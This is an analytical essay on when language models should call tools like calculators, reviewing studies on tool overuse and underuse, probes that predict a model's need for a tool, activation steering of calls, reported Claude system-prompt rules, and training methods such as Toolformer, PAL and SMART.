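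The first method used pairs of attempts at the same GSM8K training question, one that got the right answer with at most one call and one that made many calls. Training made the attempt with fewer calls more probable relative to the other. ReTool-32B, which had already learned to use Python through reinforcement learning, went from about 3.1 calls per question to 0.5, a reduction of 82.8%, and its average accuracy rose by 3%. Qwen3-8B reduced its calls by only 22.7%. Its accuracy improved slightly on average but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

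The second method changed the reward in reinforcement learning. A reward for right answers alone does not discourage extra calls, and under such a reward Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per AIME question. The paper's introduction reports a 65% increase in calls from this kind of training, but that figure seems to come from comparing different models. On simple GSM8K questions, four models trained with reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 calls, and six ordinary open models averaged 0.86. Nearly all of that difference comes from ReTool-32B, since the other three trained models averaged 0.87. The rise from 2.2 to 6.8 is better evidence because it was measured in one model during training.

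Some of those extra calls were useful. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with the interpreter from 60.7% to 92.3% on GSM8K and from 10.4% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. To find out how many calls the gains required, the researchers continued the training with a "balanced" reward. The model attempted each question 32 times. The right answers with the fewest calls earned the full reward of 1. Other right answers lost 0.05 for each call, so one with five calls would earn 0.75.

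| Model | Calls per question | Change in calls | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 → 1.7 | −66.7% | −1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.8 → 1.1 | −60.7% | +0.9% |

These are averages over GSM8K and two years of AIME. The models kept nearly all of their accuracy with well under half the calls, which is stronger evidence of overuse than the comparison of simple and complex questions. However, the smaller model lost about four points on AIME 2024, so a penalty may also remove some useful calls. All the experiments used Python for mathematics, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to search engines.

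### The case for always calling a calculator

A model should still use a tool to multiply 4,817 by 6,392. Unlike a GSM8K word problem, this question already contains the expression, so the model can only make a mistake in the calculation.

The main argument for always calling a tool is that the model can't reliably tell which of its own answers are wrong, so if it tries to skip only the unnecessary calls, it will also skip some that it needs. The other arguments are that a call uses few resources and that a working calculator makes no arithmetic mistakes.

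Suppose a model gets 985 of 1,000 multiplications right on its own and 999 with a calculator, and each call costs $0.002. Calling every time costs $2 and leaves one error. Now suppose the model calls only when it is unsure, which happens for 100 of the multiplications. Those 100 include six of the 15 errors it would make alone, so its judgement is fairly good, but the other nine errors are among the 900 it answers directly. Compared with calling every time, it saves $1.80 and makes about eight more errors, so calling every time is better if an error costs more than about 22 cents.

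A fixed policy also makes the answer easier to trust. A person who knows that every figure on an invoice came from a program does not have to wonder which ones the model computed itself.

### Objections to always calling

A model can still write an expression that the calculator misreads. A sample calculator that Anthropic provides for developers deletes every character except digits, brackets, decimal points and the four basic operators (with `*` for multiplication) before it evaluates an expression. If the model writes `4,817 × 6,392`, the calculator deletes the commas, the spaces and the `×`, and returns 48176392 without reporting an error. The result has eight digits, as the right answer does, and even passes the check of casting out nines, but a rough estimate of 30 million would show that it is wrong. Anthropic presents the code only as a demonstration, and a better calculator would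 reject the expression.

A calculator can also return an inexact result for a correct expression. In JavaScript, ordinary numbers represent whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion (16 digits). *LLM Mental Math* (GitHub user sanand0, 2025) tested models on multiplications of increasing size, and its answer key later had to be corrected because JavaScript had rounded the answer to the hardest question. A model working alone makes mistakes with long numbers much more often, so these errors are a reason to choose a calculator carefully and check its output rather than to do without one.

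Delay matters more when a task has many steps. If each call adds two seconds, an invoice that needs 50 multiplications takes 100 seconds longer with a separate call for each. But one short program can do all 50 in a single call, so the delay is mainly a reason to combine calls. It is a stronger objection to using the tool when each result determines what to calculate next.

A model that always has a calculator may also do worse without one. Zeng and colleagues' figures provide some evidence of this. After reinforcement learning with Python, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 86% on GSM8K without tools, down from 92%. It solved one of 60 AIME questions at least half the time, while the original model solved nine. The 32-billion-parameter version lost very little. These results partly support Wang and colleagues' argument that a model stops improving at tasks it uses tools for. However, a company could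 train a model to calculate well alone and still have it use a calculator once deployed.

The case for always calling applies only to tools that are cheap and harmless, unlike a paid search or a tool that issues refunds.

### What Anthropic told Claude

Developers can settle the question in advance with written instructions, as in a widely reported rule for Claude Opus 4. According to a copy of the model's instructions on the prompt-sharing site PromptHub, Claude could handle calculations with numbers of up to five digits itself but needed the analysis tool, which ran JavaScript, for six-digit numbers. The examples of questions to answer without the tool included 4,847 × 3,291, which is very similar to the running example. The examples that required the tool included 847,293 × 652,847 and the 47th Fibonacci number.

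The copy on PromptHub is unofficial. Anthropic publishes the general instructions for its chat products, but *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) points out that Anthropic left out the tool descriptions, which contained this rule. The copy also seems to be Claude's own recital of its instructions, because it includes a remark about still having to finish providing them verbatim. Some details may therefore be wrong. Anthropic has since replaced the analysis tool with a more general code tool.

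If the copy is accurate, the rule was meant to prevent overuse. The instructions gave delay as a reason to avoid the tool and told Claude, "You are more intelligent than you think". Willison observes that such instructions often list what a model did before its developer told it not to, so Claude had probably been running code for sums it could do alone. Anthropic advertised "mathematically accurate results" to users in *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai*, but its instructions told Claude not to use the tool for a four-digit multiplication. Anthropic's help page *How does Claude handle mathematical equations and calculations?* advises users to verify complex or critical calculations with specialized software or by hand.

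The examples also don't follow the rule, because they were sorted by how much work the calculation takes rather than by how many digits the numbers have. Taking 15% of 847,293 was on the list of questions to answer directly, although the number has six digits. Compound interest on $80,000 at 3.7% over 23 years required the tool, although all of those numbers are short. Both choices are sensible, because the percentage takes one easy step and the interest takes many harder ones.

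Later official instructions leave more to the model and set no digit limit. The general instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts* in April 2026, direct Claude to complete a task fully and to check its work, for example by running the analysis tool. These instructions apply only to Anthropic's own apps, so companies that build on Claude have to write their own. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* advises them to include in a tool's description when to use it.

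There is no official ChatGPT text to compare with these instructions. In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

For searches, the Claude Opus 4 instructions instead based the decision on how quickly the answer changes. Claude was to search immediately for facts that change daily or monthly, and never for stable ones. For facts in between, such as the population of Tokyo, it was to answer from memory and offer to search. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of later instructions from leaked-system-prompts, has Claude search Anthropic's documentation before answering questions about the company's products. Such rules suit search because facts can change after a model is trained.

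### A fixed limit or the model's judgement

A digit limit is easy to follow and doesn't require the model to know how reliable it is, but the right limit depends on the model. When sanand0 tested models in May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models got six of seven multiplications right, failing only the one with nine-digit numbers, while the latest Anthropic, Google and Llama models got four.

A limit can also become outdated. Willison noticed that Claude 3.7 had instructions to number each letter when counting the letters in a word. Anthropic dropped them for Claude 4, which correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" without them. Likewise, an old digit limit would cause a model that has since improved to make needless calls.

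The larger problem is that a digit limit ignores how much a mistake matters. Under the reported rule, every model would answer 4,817 × 6,392 directly, whether for a quick estimate or for an invoice. The next table shows the expected-value rule applied to three models that Baherwani and colleagues tested on four-digit multiplication without written steps, assuming that answers with a calculator are right 99.9% of the time and that a call costs $0.002.

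| Model | Errors in 1,000 products without a tool | Calling pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 685 | $0.003 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | $0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7 | $0.33 |

Written working would reduce the errors and raise these amounts. For an invoice, all three models should still use the calculator.

A model that decides case by case whether to call a tool can take into account what a number is for, such as the total on an invoice. A rule based only on the number of digits doesn't account for this. But the model also has to estimate its own accuracy, and it can do this badly. Qwen3-8B called Python for questions it nearly always got right and often skipped it for questions it nearly always got wrong.

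A developer can split the decision to call a calculator between the application and the model. The developer tests the model to find the size of product at which its accuracy drops below what the application requires, then has the application force a call above that size, using settings such as those OpenAI offers. For smaller calculations, the model decides, under an instruction to call the calculator whenever someone will rely on the exact figure. The developer has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

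## Whether models act on their own estimate of need

When a model computes 4,817 × 6,392 without a calculator and gets it wrong, the transcript doesn't show why it didn't use the tool. The model may have overestimated its own ability, or its activations may have contained a sign that the multiplication was too hard, but this sign didn't affect the decision. Better calibration would help only in the first case.

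To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to measure three things that can disagree:

- the model's actual need, found by making it answer repeatedly without tools;
- its estimate of that need, which the evaluator can ask for or try to read from the activations with a probe;
- the call it makes or skips.

Several recent papers conclude that models often estimate correctly when they need a tool but fail to act on that estimate. There is strong evidence that models' tool calls don't match their actual need, but much weaker evidence that models estimate that need correctly, especially for arithmetic.

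### Need and calls in four open models

Cheng and colleagues compared whether models needed a tool with whether they called one, using two Qwen3 and two Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and sums of up to 39 single digits. They also used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model counted as needing the tool for a question if it got any of ten unaided attempts wrong. Each model then answered every question once at temperature 0, with a calculator or a search tool available. These are the counts for arithmetic.

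| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 54.0% |

Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, and Llama 3.2 3B mostly underused it. Qwen3-8B called it for 76% of the problems where it needed help and 45% of the others, so its calls followed need to some extent. Llama 3.2 3B called it for 25% of the problems where it needed help and 31% of the others, so it was slightly less likely to use the calculator when it needed help.

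The mismatch rate counts unneeded calls and missed calls equally, although their consequences are very different. Most of Qwen3-8B's 1,526 unneeded calls wasted a few tokens each. Llama 3.2 3B didn't call the calculator on 1,559 problems that it couldn't reliably solve on its own.

On TruthfulQA the mismatch ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%, and the direction of the errors changed for some models. Qwen3-8B skipped 146 searches it needed and made 108 it didn't need. Qwen3-4B, which had underused the calculator, made unneeded searches more often than it skipped needed ones. A general tendency to overuse or underuse tools can't explain this change in direction.

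### Two directions in the network

Cheng and colleagues then looked for need and calls inside the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal state h at each layer has 4,096 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability:

P = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w define a direction, and the probability rises as the state moves along it. The researchers trained one probe to predict need, with weights w<sub>c</sub>, and another to predict the call, with weights w<sub>a</sub>.

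The probes were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 in much of the middle and later layers of most models. On TruthfulQA, it reached that level in far fewer places. On both datasets, it was easier to predict whether a model would call a tool than whether it needed one.

The angle between the directions is given by their cosine,

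(w<sub>c</sub> · w<sub>a</sub>)/(|w<sub>c</sub>| |w<sub>a</sub>|),

which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. If they are orthogonal, moving the state towards "tool needed" leaves the call probe's output unchanged. In the Qwen models the directions partly aligned in some earlier positions. In the last layers at the final token of the prompt, where the network is about to choose between a call and an answer, the cosine was close to zero in all four models. In the much larger Llama 3.1 70B it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

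Cheng and colleagues take this near-orthogonality as the reason information about need doesn't turn into calls, but it may only restate the mismatch between need and calls in geometric terms. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, so near-orthogonality is normal for unrelated properties. In the counts above, need and calls are barely related, with a Matthews coefficient of 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and −0.07 for Llama 3.2 3B. Orthogonal probes can also give correlated outputs. Before the conversion to probabilities, the covariance of their outputs is w<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>Σw<sub>a</sub>, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the internal states. For orthogonal probes, this is zero only in special cases, such as when the states vary equally in every direction.

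For individual questions, the researchers also compared whether Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B needed a tool, whether the probe predicted that need, and whether the model called the tool. In most cases where the call didn't match the need, the probe was right about the need, which the researchers call a "knowing-doing gap". But any accurate predictor of need would produce this pattern. If a rule that only counts digits predicted need correctly 90% of the time, most of the model's mismatches would fall on questions where the rule was right, but that wouldn't show that the model knew the rule and ignored it.

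The evidence about what controls the call is better. When Cheng and colleagues pushed the model's internal state along the call direction, they corrected between 94.5% and 100% of the mismatches on arithmetic. Gong and colleagues found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B by averaging the difference in internal state between requests to write code and requests to discuss it. Adding this direction produced a call on every test prompt, and after they adjusted its strength, it worked equally well for web searches, database queries and emails. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, it induced calls in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. So the call depends on a signal that a request's wording can switch on or off. Gong and colleagues didn't measure whether the model could do the tasks alone, so need may influence the same signal.

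### Letting the probe decide

If a probe can predict need, software can use it to overrule the model. Cheng and colleagues tested this on new questions by forcing a call whenever the need probe predicted need and blocking the call otherwise. The table shows the resulting mismatch and the mismatch a model would have if it never called a tool, which equals the share of questions in the full set on which it needs one.

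| Model and questions | Model decides | Never calls | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 14.4% | 9.42% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | 26.3% | 19.92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 40.6% | 14.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | 27.9% | 15.85% |

Removing the calculator would have achieved most of the fall from 41.58% to 9.42%. The result for Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic is more convincing, because neither always calling a tool nor never calling one would come close to 14.75%. The comparison also doesn't show whether the final answers improved.

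Sun and colleagues measured both accuracy and the number of tool calls. Their When2Tool collection has 18 environments, such as a calculator, a code interpreter and a date tool, each with easy, medium and hard tasks. Three environments require chains of three dependent steps. On the 2,250 test tasks without chains, models called tools freely when the prompt had no rule about using them. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

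The researchers tried to reduce the calls by telling models to use tools only if necessary, or that tools were expensive and they should use them sparingly. They also had models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Their own method, Probe&Prefill, reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and starts the reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", which the model then continues. The table shows the average change across six models, relative to a prompt with no rule, with accuracy in percentage points.

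| Method | Calls per task | Accuracy | Calls per hard task | Accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 | −0.04 | −1.9 |
| "Sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 | −0.35 | −11.1 |
| "Only if necessary", with reasoning first | −0.82 | −15.8 | −0.70 | −23.2 |
| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 | −0.24 | −0.8 |

Models told to call tools sparingly skipped calls they needed as well as calls they didn't. Probe&Prefill removed about as many calls, 38% of the total, but reduced accuracy only a fifth as much, because most of the calls it removed were on easy and medium tasks.

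Reasoning first looks worst in the table largely because it broke tool calling in the Llama models. These models wrote that they would use a tool and then almost never produced a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning helped Qwen3-14B. The instruction to call sparingly lowered its accuracy by 16.3 points without reasoning and by 8.2 points with it, although the instruction also prevented fewer calls with reasoning.

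The average for Probe&Prefill hides similar differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2. The larger model's accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every probe threshold the researchers tested, and its tool calls hardly changed. Its gain therefore probably came from having a sentence at the start of the reply rather than from the probe's output.

Training the models themselves reduced tool calls less reliably. Sun and colleagues trained three models on examples that showed direct answers to tasks the model could solve and tool calls for tasks it couldn't. With 900 examples, Qwen3-1.7B made 18% fewer calls, but Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B made slightly more. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but it made 0.95 calls per task, and 1.00 after training on 6,000 examples. With Probe&Prefill, it made 0.58 calls per task with 88.5% accuracy.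 The researchers don't rule out that a different training method would work better.

### When models state their need

The simplest way to learn a model's estimate of need is to ask for it. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues had each model answer "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool before it worked on the question. The answers correlated only weakly with actual need, with Matthews coefficients between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic. Qwen3-8B's answers scored 0.20, about the same as its ordinary tool calls. Llama 3.1 8B said it didn't need a tool for any of the TruthfulQA questions.

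Asking for an estimate also changed what the models did. When asked, Qwen3-8B reversed its decision about whether to use the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems, and its calls then contradicted its stated estimates only 2% of the time. A model may therefore follow an estimate closely once it is in the text, even if the estimate is wrong. We also can't tell from a stated estimate what the model would have done if it hadn't been asked.

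Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, avoided this problem by asking models which tools a task requires and observing their tool calls in separate runs. In one run of their test procedure, KAPRO, a model gets a task and a list of tools and must name the essential ones without starting the task. In another run, the model gets the same task and may use the tools. The dataset, KAware, has 1,076 tasks. Tools are necessary for 310 of them, such as those that involve live data, and for parts of another 368. The other 398 are "internal" tasks, such as translation and summarization, for which a model should need no tool.

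The score for each task is the Jaccard similarity between the model's selection and the correct set, which is the number of tools in both divided by the number in either. For an internal task the correct set is empty, so a model scores 1 if it selects no tools and 0 otherwise. These are the results on internal tasks for four of the 18 models.

| Model | Stated choice correct | Actual choice correct | Correct statement but wrong call | Tasks solved |
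|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 46.5% | 9.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.2% | 58.5% | 38.9% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 32.7% | 45.5% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 44.7% | 14.5% | 42.0% | 96.2% |

GPT-5 almost always said that it needed no tool, yet it called one in 40% of tasks. GPT-5.5 both stated and acted on the correct choice less often. Some other models called tools less often than they said they needed them. GPT-4o, for example, listed tools as essential for three quarters of the tasks but did nearly half of them without any. Its calls matched the labels more closely than its statements did, so "knows but doesn't act" is not an accurate description of GPT-4o.

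The last column gives reason to doubt the labels. GPT-5.5 called tools more often than GPT-5 and solved far more tasks. Across all 18 models, the share of internal tasks done without tools correlates with the share solved at about −0.77. If these tasks needed no tools, models that avoided tools shouldn't have solved fewer of them. Li and colleagues used AI models to label tools as necessary or not from their descriptions. They used the same label for every model and never measured whether each model could do the tasks alone. Another AI model graded the answers and may have favored those obtained with tools.

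Even with correct labels, GPT-5's behavior doesn't necessarily show that it fails to act on its own estimate of need. The researchers asked which tools were essential, but they didn't tell it to avoid the others in the run with tools. A model can rate a calculator as inessential for a multiplication and, without contradiction, still use it to reduce the risk of error. That is the right decision if the result will go on an invoice.

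The conflict between judgment and action is clearer when searches keep failing. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a source that returned nothing useful. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents judged the results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most rarely stopped searching for that reason. Adding a stopping rule to the prompt only partly worked. Every model did better when the surrounding software made it answer after five results in a row that it had judged useless. The agents' judgments were explicit and correct, so better self-knowledge wouldn't have helped. However, they were judging results they had already received, which is easier than judging their own ability.

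### What the probes read

The claim that models "already know" when they need a tool rests mainly on probes. In When2Tool, Sun and colleagues' probes predicted from the prompt alone whether a model would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. These scores don't prove self-knowledge, because a probe may learn which questions are hard in general, as Kadavath and colleagues warned about a similar predictor. For example, it could learn that models fail on questions with numbers in the billions, which a person could also learn from the questions alone.

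When2Tool makes failures easy to predict, because its hard calculator tasks use numbers of up to 12 digits and its hard history tasks are about invented events. Judging by Qwen3-4B's success rates at the three difficulty levels, the level alone would predict its failures with an AUROC of about 0.74. The probe for Qwen3-4B scored 0.95 overall and at least 0.91 within each level, so it uses information beyond the level. That information could still come from the question itself. For example, tasks that require a cryptographic hash are easy to tell apart from tasks at the same level that require a date.

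Sun and colleagues tested this with a second probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. They also replaced the probe with the model's own estimates while keeping the same opening sentences. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy, with calls per task in brackets. The columns group settings with similar numbers of calls.

| Signal | More calls | Medium | Fewer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the model's failures | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.46) |
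| Probe trained on easy and hard labels | – | 85.5% (0.64) | 82.2% (0.47) |
| Probability of answering "No" when asked if it can do without tools | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) | 81.4% (0.50) |
| Stated confidence | – | – | 82.4% (0.52) |
| Probability of starting a call | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) | 78.4% (0.45) |

The probe trained on the model's failures was about three points better than the one trained on difficulty labels. But it had 900 training examples instead of 600, and only its examples included medium tasks, so part of its lead may come from better training data. The difficulty probe did about as well as asking the model. Sun and colleagues accept that their results don't show that the main probe is independent of visible difficulty.

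Probes also do worse on factual questions than on arithmetic. Difficulty is harder to see in factual questions, so this again suggests that the probes detect visible difficulty. In Llama 3.1 70B, Cheng and colleagues' need probe scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the tested positions on arithmetic and at 40% on TruthfulQA. When Sun and colleagues applied their When2Tool probe to six sets of factual questions without retraining it, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

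A more direct test is to predict one model's errors from another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If Llama's activations predict Qwen's errors as well as Qwen's own do, the probe must be detecting something about the question that both models represent. On full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. But the models succeeded or failed together on at least three quarters of the questions, which could hide an advantage. So the researchers also tested the probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

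On those questions, a model's own activations predicted its errors better than other models' activations did when the questions were factual, but not when they were mathematical. The factual advantage was small. On the trivia set TriviaQA, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter model. It grew in the later layers, which is consistent with each model retrieving different facts from its training. On the mathematics set MATH, other models' activations predicted the model's errors better, by at most 0.011.

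A small advantage is consistent with other work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Adding the models' internal states to a predictor that already used features of the question raised its AUROC by about 0.05. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that when a model misjudged whether its answer was right, probes trained to detect right answers often followed the model's judgment. Such a probe detects the model's opinion of its answer, which may be wrong.

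The accuracy of the signal matters more than its source when a model decides whether to use a calculator. A model that has learned that multiplying long numbers is hard, and calls the calculator when it has to do so, decides well without any private knowledge of its own abilities. But a developer could then get much of the benefit from a rule based on the size of the numbers, which is easier to check than a probe. A signal specific to the model would be more valuable for factual questions, where no such rule is available.

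### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies tested plain multiplication with difficulty held constant. An evaluator could have two models attempt each of several thousand four-digit multiplication problems 100 times without tools, using problems with the same number of non-zero digits and similar carries. The useful problems are those that one model nearly always solves and the other often misses.

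The evaluator would then predict the first model's failures on these problems using three sources: that model's activations, the other model's activations, and visible features such as the digits and carries. If the first model's own activations predicted its failures best, they would contain information about its ability. If all three sources predicted the failures equally well, the probe would be measuring the difficulty of the problems.

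The test needs many such problems. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, chance alone moves an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.04, which is more than the advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on trivia. With 1,000 of each, chance moves it by about 0.013. Their smaller mathematics set had only 142 to 216 disagreements between each pair of models, so the test could easily have missed a small advantage there. The result on MATH is more reliable because each pair had at least 2,500 disagreements.

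Even a clear advantage wouldn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, an evaluator could push the model's internal state along the need direction and count the tool calls. Cheng and colleagues did this only for the call direction, on the grounds that no output directly shows a model's internal estimate of need. But a change in the number of calls would be visible. If calls became more frequent, and equally strong pushes in random directions had no such effect, the need signal would have some influence on the decision, and training could try to strengthen it. If nothing changed, the activations might contain information from which a probe can calculate need, without the model itself forming an estimate it could act on.

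## Teaching the decision from examples

If a model calls tools when it doesn't need them, or fails to call them when it does, a developer can train it on examples of the right choice. In supervised training, the developer collects texts that show the desired behavior and adjusts the model to make each token in them more probable given the tokens before it. One example might contain 4,817 × 6,392 followed by a calculator call, and another might contain 20 + 20 followed by "40". The hard part is deciding which questions should come with a call.

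### Toolformer's filter

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model produce its own examples. They took ordinary web pages and used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to add calls in three steps:

1. **Sample.** A prompt with a few handwritten examples asks GPT-J to insert calls into a text. The software finds the positions where GPT-J is most likely to open a call and samples several calls at each.
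2. **Execute.** The software runs every call and records the result.
3. **Filter.** It keeps a call only if the result makes the text that follows easier for GPT-J to predict.

The filter measures this with a weighted loss over the next five tokens:

L(z) = −Σ<sub>t</sub> w<sub>t</sub> ln P(x<sub>t</sub> | z, preceding text),

where z is whatever the software adds to the prompt, and the weights w<sub>t</sub> fall from 5/15 for the next token to 1/15 for the fifth. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without a call or the loss with a call but no result, whichever is lower. The software keeps the call if

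L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold. Comparing with a call that has no result matters because the call's input can itself give away some of the text that follows.

Suppose a web page says that 4,817 boxes of 6,392 screws contain "30790264 screws." The table shows invented probabilities for the five tokens after "contain".

| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
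|---|---|---|---|---|
| 307 | 5/15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 902 | 4/15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3/15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| screws | 2/15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| . | 1/15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Loss** | | **2.61** | **2.53** | **0.10** |

The result lowers the loss by 2.53 − 0.10 = 2.43, so the call passes a threshold of 1. If the page had said that 20 + 20 is 40, and the model already gave "40" a probability of 0.95, a calculator could have lowered the loss by at most 0.02, and the filter would have rejected the call. The filter therefore estimates how much a tool helps one particular model, without human labels.

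In one real text, about the temperature of Venus, dividing 735 by 499 lowered the loss by 1.59. In another, about 85 hospital patients (23% of the total), GPT-J divided 85 by 23, which didn't help predict the next figure, and the loss rose by 0.02. The filter can also reward an irrelevant result. A search for "Fast train success" returned a passage about a 1971 pop single, yet it lowered the loss by 0.92 on a page about getting ahead in life. And because the filter compares results with the page rather than with the truth, a correct product may fail the filter if the page contains a wrong one.

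More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 reduced the number from 3,680 to 138.

After training on the filtered texts, the model solved 40.4% of the word problems in the ASDiv test, compared with 7.5% for the original GPT-J and 14.0% for the much larger GPT-3. It called the calculator on 97.9% of the problems in three such tests. The researchers made it call a tool whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, so this rate doesn't show that it judged nearly all of the problems too hard.

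The model was more selective under the usual rule, which opens a call only if the marker is the most likely token. It called a tool for 40.3% of a set of factual statements. It got 44.3% of the others right, compared with 34.9% for the whole set when it had no tools, so it tended to skip calls where it could do without them. But it skipped too many, since the top-ten rule, which called a tool for almost every statement, raised its overall score from 47.8% to 53.5%. Schick and colleagues also note that the decision was sensitive to wording and ignored the resources a call uses.

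### Always writing code

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) avoids the decision by prompting a model to write a program for every problem, which a Python interpreter runs to get the answer. With this method, OpenAI's Codex scored 15 percentage points higher on GSM8K than Google's much larger PaLM-540B did when it wrote out its reasoning.

Writing code suits a multiplication like 4,817 × 6,392, but it doesn't suit every task. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all now old, on 14 tasks that a program can solve. The table shows the success rates of two OpenAI models on four of these tasks. In Game 24, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals 24.

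| Task | GPT-4o: text only | Code only | Free choice | GPT-4o-mini: text only | Code only | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 38% | 100% | 84% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Game 24 | 23% | 5% | 18% | 16% | 9% | 62% |
| Questions about dates | 88% | 64% | 76% | 85% | 57% | 74% |
| Path planning | 44% | 71% | 54% | 21% | 58% | 26% |

Code worked better than text for multiplication and path planning, but worse for questions about dates. The 5% for Game 24 understates what code can do, because models told to use code often wrote programs that checked a few guesses instead of searching through all combinations. A differently worded instruction raised GPT-4o's score to 88%.

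GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o-mini but was worse at deciding when to multiply numbers using code. It multiplied short numbers correctly in text and long ones correctly in code, but it also multiplied many medium-length numbers in text and got some wrong. GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5 switched to code as soon as the numbers became slightly difficult, and made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's errors to overconfidence. GPT-4o still beat GPT-4o-mini on 11 of the 14 tasks when both could choose between text and code, so a model can be more capable overall and still be worse at making that choice.

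Asking the models to rate their confidence in answering with text and with code before choosing had mixed effects. On multiplication, GPT-4o scored 91% this way, but GPT-4o-mini scored 42%. A follow-up paper, *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), trained a separate model to guide the choice and added automatic checks of the answers, which together raised GPT-4o's average score on 37 tasks from 53.3 to 86.4.

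A developer can also choose the format of each training example to suit the model. In *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote a text solution and a code solution for each training question. They put each solution in the model's prompt as an example, measured how many of 100 other questions the model then got right, and used the results to decide which solution to train on. After this training, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters averaged 45.0% on six tests, compared with 40.3% to 43.6% for three other ways of combining text and code. The procedure tests which kind of solution is a better example for the model, but does not directly test which questions the model can solve alone.

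### Labels from GPT-4o

*SMART* trains models on nearly 5,000 questions that mix easy and hard steps. The questions cover mathematics, facts that change over time, and requests with missing details that the model has to ask the user about. GPT-4o divided each question into steps, labelled each step as needing a tool or not, and wrote a justification for each label. The trained model learns to produce these justifications too.

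The paper defines the overuse rate as

O = α × β,

where α is the share of questions the model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those on which it calls at least one tool when it can. If a model can answer 80% of questions alone and calls a tool on half of them, its overuse rate is 40%. The rate can never exceed α, so a weak model gets a low rate even if it nearly always calls. Before training, Mistral-7B had an overuse rate of 12.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Llama 3.1 8B had one of 35.6%. But Mistral could solve only 17.25% of the problems alone, so β works out at about 72%, compared with 67% for Llama.

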